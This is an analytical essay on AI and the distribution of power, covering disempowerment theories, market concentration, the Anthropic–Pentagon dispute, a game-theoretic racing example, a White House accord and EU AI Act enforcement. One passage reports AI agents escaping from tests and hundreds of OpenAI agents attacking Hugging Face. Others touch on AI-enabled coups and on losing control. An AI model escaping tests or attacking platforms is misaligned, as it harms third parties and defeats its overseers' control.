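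A critic in the tradition of Mills would point to the owners of the machines, who receive 96 percent of the income in the last row and have good reason to lobby against change. This reply is strong as long as people own and direct the machines. It would be weaker if, as Kulveit and colleagues think possible, AI systems came to make most economic decisions and the owners could no longer follow those decisions. The coercion view also explains why exploitation might come next. Once citizens have little left to withhold, the first ruler who wants to exploit them can do so with little to lose, even if his predecessors meant no harm.

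Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a way to describe citizens' loss of influence without blaming anyone for it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things. A group must be able to choose its goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting. It also needs enough strength and flexibility to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system that carry out its decisions must have goals close enough to its own.

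Voters have such a loop when they learn from the news that hospitals are getting worse, elect a party that promises to spend more on them, and see the money arrive. The loop can fail at any point. AI-written reports may hide the decline, or officials may rely on systems optimized for something else, such as lower costs. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and that this could happen with AI far below superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at almost everything. They add that control is relative, because one group may keep it while another loses it.

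Their definition distinguishes Norway from Oman better than a measure of welfare would. Both governments spent oil money on things their people wanted. Norwegians could also change their government's goals by electing a different one, whereas Omanis depended on Sultan Qaboos continuing to want what they wanted.

### How citizens might keep their influence

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment leaves out people who fight back. He says it treats society as a set of interacting systems, and cites Mills's 1959 criticism that Parsons's kind of theory neglected conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it. He expects organised resistance, and conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their work to it.

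Jedlička's examples support both sides. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he admits that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, which a more automated state might not need to do. American film and television writers had more success in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on studios' use of AI. They won because the studios still needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues would point out. But rules that people win while they are needed may stay in force after they no longer are.

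Legal rights can help people keep their influence after the economy stops needing their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on their pensions than on schools, largely because pensioners vote. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because pensioners also have allies in younger workers, who expect to retire one day and would otherwise have to support their parents. In a fully automated economy, those allies would have no leverage from their work either.

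Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because institutions differ between countries. He thinks the European Union's protections for workers may soften the loss of jobs, and that China's government can control how companies use AI. *The Intelligence Curse* reports a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition puts pressure on every country to automate, including those with good institutions. The strength of that pressure will depend on how much a country loses by keeping people in charge, which nobody has yet measured.

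Slow adoption of AI would give institutions more time to adapt. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1920. AI may spread faster, since it can use computers and networks that companies already have. Workers' share of income is an imperfect measure of how far AI has replaced human labor. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable for over a century, but other measures of it fell by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before today's AI systems existed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking the share of output that comes from AI and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

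In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as an unlikely but very harmful outcome, and thinks AI could instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Much would depend on who owned the machines. If citizens held shares in AI companies, they would have an income that did not depend on their work or on a government's generosity, though they would still need courts to protect their property.

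Alaska has tried something close to this. It has invested part of its oil income in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the payment, because legislators must approve it each year like other spending. Legislators have often paid less than the old formula would have given. But they have to face the voters, and they have not abolished the dividend.

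## AI companies, governments and agreements to slow development, 2025 to 2026

Alaskans can argue over their oil dividend because the state owns much of the land the oil comes from, but most of the chips and data centres used for AI belong to a few companies. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

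Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Business spending on these models is also concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on building language models into their own software, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Two years earlier, OpenAI had received 50 percent and Anthropic 12 percent. A company that sells models can evidently lose nearly half its share in two years, whereas no other company could soon replace the chipmaker TSMC.

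### What kind of power the companies have

Nvidia can hold its position without threatening anyone. Many developers write software for its chips because other developers do, and one who switches alone gives up the tools that the others share. This is an equilibrium like driving on the right, but here one company collects money from everyone who follows the convention. That is hard to explain on the coercion view, because customers buy the chips willingly and gain from them. The coordination view explains why they buy the chips but not why Nvidia can charge so much.

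Stead and Hobbs, who adapt Weber's definition, consider a concentration of power extreme only if AI enables a few people to gain power, they use it to disempower most others, and nobody can then reverse the result. The market figures are relevant mainly to the first condition. Customers' spending has changed rapidly, which is evidence against the third condition, at least for companies that sell models.

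The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Power and AI* that people who control AI systems can have power over others by affecting their interests, options, or beliefs and desires. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he describes "intermediary power", the power held by those who run the systems people use to deal with one another. A company that decides which posts each user sees, for example, shapes how millions of people relate to each other without giving any of them an order. Lazar asks what such power is for, how its holders use it, and whether they are the right people to have it, so a company may have a good purpose for its power and still be unable to justify holding it.

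In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue that AI has added a fourth face of power to the three that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes described. They call it pre-emptive power, which means predicting what is likely to happen and shaping the outcome in advance. A forecast in a report has little of this power until someone connects it to alerts, queues and automatic responses. The system then rules out some possibilities before anyone makes a visible decision.

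Suppose a river authority uses a model to rank stretches of levee for repair based on past insurance claims. The two poor households behind one stretch have never had insurance, so that stretch always ranks last, and nobody inspects it or raises it at a meeting. Bachrach and Baratz described how power can keep issues off the agenda. The ranking has the same effect, but nobody had to suppress a complaint or even know that the two households existed.

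Tumin and Edelmann recommend asking who chose an AI system's objectives, data and thresholds, and who can override it. This advice is useful, but it makes pre-emptive power look more like a faster version of the second face of power than a fourth. They also say that Nvidia, TSMC, the large cloud companies and Palantir increasingly determine what governments can hope to do. Their paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it can't show how far this influence has gone.

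### A dispute over military use of Claude

An AI company may set conditions for a government that depends on it. Early in 2026, the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement on 26 February that the company would continue to prohibit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. But he thought current AI was too unreliable for such weapons, and the law was too far behind what AI could do with scattered data about people.

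According to Amodei's statement, the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over private industry, to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures while the case continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

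Any customer may refuse to renew a contract. The label went further, because it could cost Anthropic business with other companies that supply the military. This was coercion in the ordinary sense, and it did not change Anthropic's terms. Luhmann would say the department's power over Anthropic failed when the department had to carry out its threat. Its power over other suppliers may have grown, since they saw what happened.

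On Sharp's theory, Anthropic had withheld skills that the government needed. But the government could turn to another supplier, much as Nixon found an official willing to dismiss the special prosecutor. One company's refusal restrains a government only if its competitors also refuse, and they have a financial reason to accept the work.

Lazar's question about who should hold power is harder to answer here. Americans elect the president but not the head of Anthropic, which is a good reason to object when a company decides what the army may do. It is a weaker reason to let the department decide alone, because Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind the department and every supplier.

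### Why one company might not slow down alone

Competition creates a similar problem for a company that wants to develop AI more slowly. In this invented example, two equal companies share a market worth 100. If both race or both slow down, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster is 10 percent if both slow down, 35 percent if one races, and 40 percent if both race.

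The table shows what one company can expect, depending on how much a disaster would cost it.

| What the company does | What its rival does | Result if a disaster costs it 100 | Result if a disaster costs it 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 40 | 30 |
| Races | Slows down | 45 | 10 |
| Slows down | Races | −15 | −50 |
| Races | Races | 10 | −30 |

If the loss from a disaster is 100, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 40 they get if both slow down to the 10 they get if both race. Like the households that would not pay for a levee, they could not rely on a promise to cooperate. If the loss is 200, each company prefers to slow down as long as the other does, so they need reliable information about each other more than a penalty. In either case, neither should slow down alone, because one company racing is nearly as dangerous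 as two.

These figures include only the companies' own losses. Everyone else might lose thousands in a disaster, so the public could want a slowdown even when both companies would rather race. This is the best argument for a public authority here, because an agreement between the companies would protect other people only as far as the companies' own interests required.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit this reasoning fairly well. In February, as Semafor reported, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. With such a lead, it could stop for a while and still be ahead.

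In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and establishing cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A company risks much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so it can admit them before its competitors do. Evaluators could make the later steps possible by telling each company what the others are doing, but only if the companies fear a disaster enough to be in the right-hand column.

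### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

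None of this requires anyone to slow down, so Nvidia, which sells more chips when its customers build faster, could sign without losing sales.

The accord states a shared goal, but Parsons's definition of power also requires a penalty for refusal. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In Parsons's terms, Trump was appealing to the companies' commitments rather than using power.

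The accord could still lead to penalties that its signatories did not write into it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking such a public promise. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) adds that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court might then hold a company liable for skipping an audit that its competitors carry out. But Londono notes that the companies choose their own auditors, so a company can look for a lenient one.

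The government has since set up bodies to study the problem. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which must report within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The trade commission is investigating several AI companies. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and advise on legislation that avoids burdensome rules, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

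Congress could make the promises binding, and the signatories acknowledged in the accord that this might eventually make sense. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote, but Trump opposes binding rules and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and perhaps 40 in the House.

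Some states have acted without Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

### The European Union's power to fine

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to Parsons's definition. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, or for failing to hand over information properly. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers apply wherever a company is based and include restricting a model's access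 to the European market.

A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue is about eleven days' revenue. The European rules do not forbid racing. If they did, and if the market shares in the example were a year's revenue, a company that raced alone would take in 80 and pay a fine of at most 2.4. Racing alone gains it 5 in the first column, so it would race and pay the fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from Europe, losing that market would cost it 16, and it would do better to slow down with its rival. The power to block a model is therefore probably more important than the fine.

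Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the EU AI Act. This is some evidence that they accept the Act's obligations, but a company might sign only to keep its European customers, and American companies had no vote on the law. We therefore can't tell from the signatures whether the companies regard the obligations as legitimate, as Parsons's definition of power requires.

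The European Commission's AI Office, which had dealt with companies cooperatively until August, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) described draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

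In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own, had escaped from tests. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

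The EU's limited ability to check whether companies comply weakens its rules more than the size of the fine does, because regulators cannot fine a company for a breach they cannot detect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from November that urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories objected that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to develop the ability to check these declarations.

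So the EU can fine companies but has limited information about them, while the accord promises that information but has no penalties. If the companies' situation matches the right-hand column of the example, honest audits under the accord might help them more than the EU's fines would. If it matches the left-hand column, audits would only show that everyone was racing.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

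Rules can also protect the companies that already lead. If an annual audit cost $20 million, it would take 0.04 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion a year and 20 percent at one that brings in $100 million. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors.

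The accord is poor evidence for this suspicion so far, because only its six signatories have taken on its burdens. The suspicion would be more serious if Congress applied the same rules to everyone. California's law limits the problem by applying to large developers, though a small company that expects to grow will still have to plan for it.

An agreement between AI companies to slow development would raise much more suspicion of collusion than an agreement to hire auditors. American antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, even if they think the public would benefit. AI companies might therefore need a government's permission to agree on a pace, as well as its help in enforcing it.

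A government that helps AI companies slow development would gain power. To enforce a slowdown, officials would have to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what they use them for, and be able to stop them. This is easier when supply is concentrated, because a few chipmakers and cloud companies could provide much of the information. With the same information and powers, whoever controls the enforcement agency could stop everyone's work except that of a favoured company or a secret government project. The agency would then have the exclusive access to advanced AI that makes an AI-enabled coup easier.

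In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that power over AI is already moving this way in the United States. Officials have considered restricting open-source models, which anyone can download. Access to the strongest models has narrowed to trusted partners, and intelligence agencies have gained influence over policy. He attributes this to cautious decisions by companies and hurried reactions by officials rather than to a plan. They often partly reversed these steps, but some of the change usually remained.

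His argument is a problem for people who treat a slowdown purely as coordination. The companies and the government might all gain from it while users, smaller developers and other countries lose access and have no say. A slowdown could still be good for those left out, since they might gain most from avoiding a disaster, but they would need some way to find out whether it was helping or harming them.

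In the example, a joint slowdown cuts the chance of a disaster from 40 to 10 percent. If the companies released fewer models but the risk stayed at 40 percent, they would have a cartel. To tell the difference, it would help to know whether escapes and break-ins had become rarer, and whether the leading companies had stopped work that would have made them money or only work they could not yet do. Higher prices would not settle the question, because a real slowdown might raise them too. A real slowdown should also let newcomers sell any model that meets the same safety standard, which a cartel would have good reason to prevent. People outside the companies would have to choose the auditors and see their findings, because members of a cartel would also describe their agreement as a restraint.

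American carmakers faced a similar suspicion in the 1960s. They had agreed to share research and patents on smog-reducing devices, and presented the agreement as a public service. They told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved four devices from other manufacturers in 1964, the carmakers found that they could fit controls a year earlier. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used their cooperation to delay the devices. The carmakers settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to hold back one another's work on pollution control.
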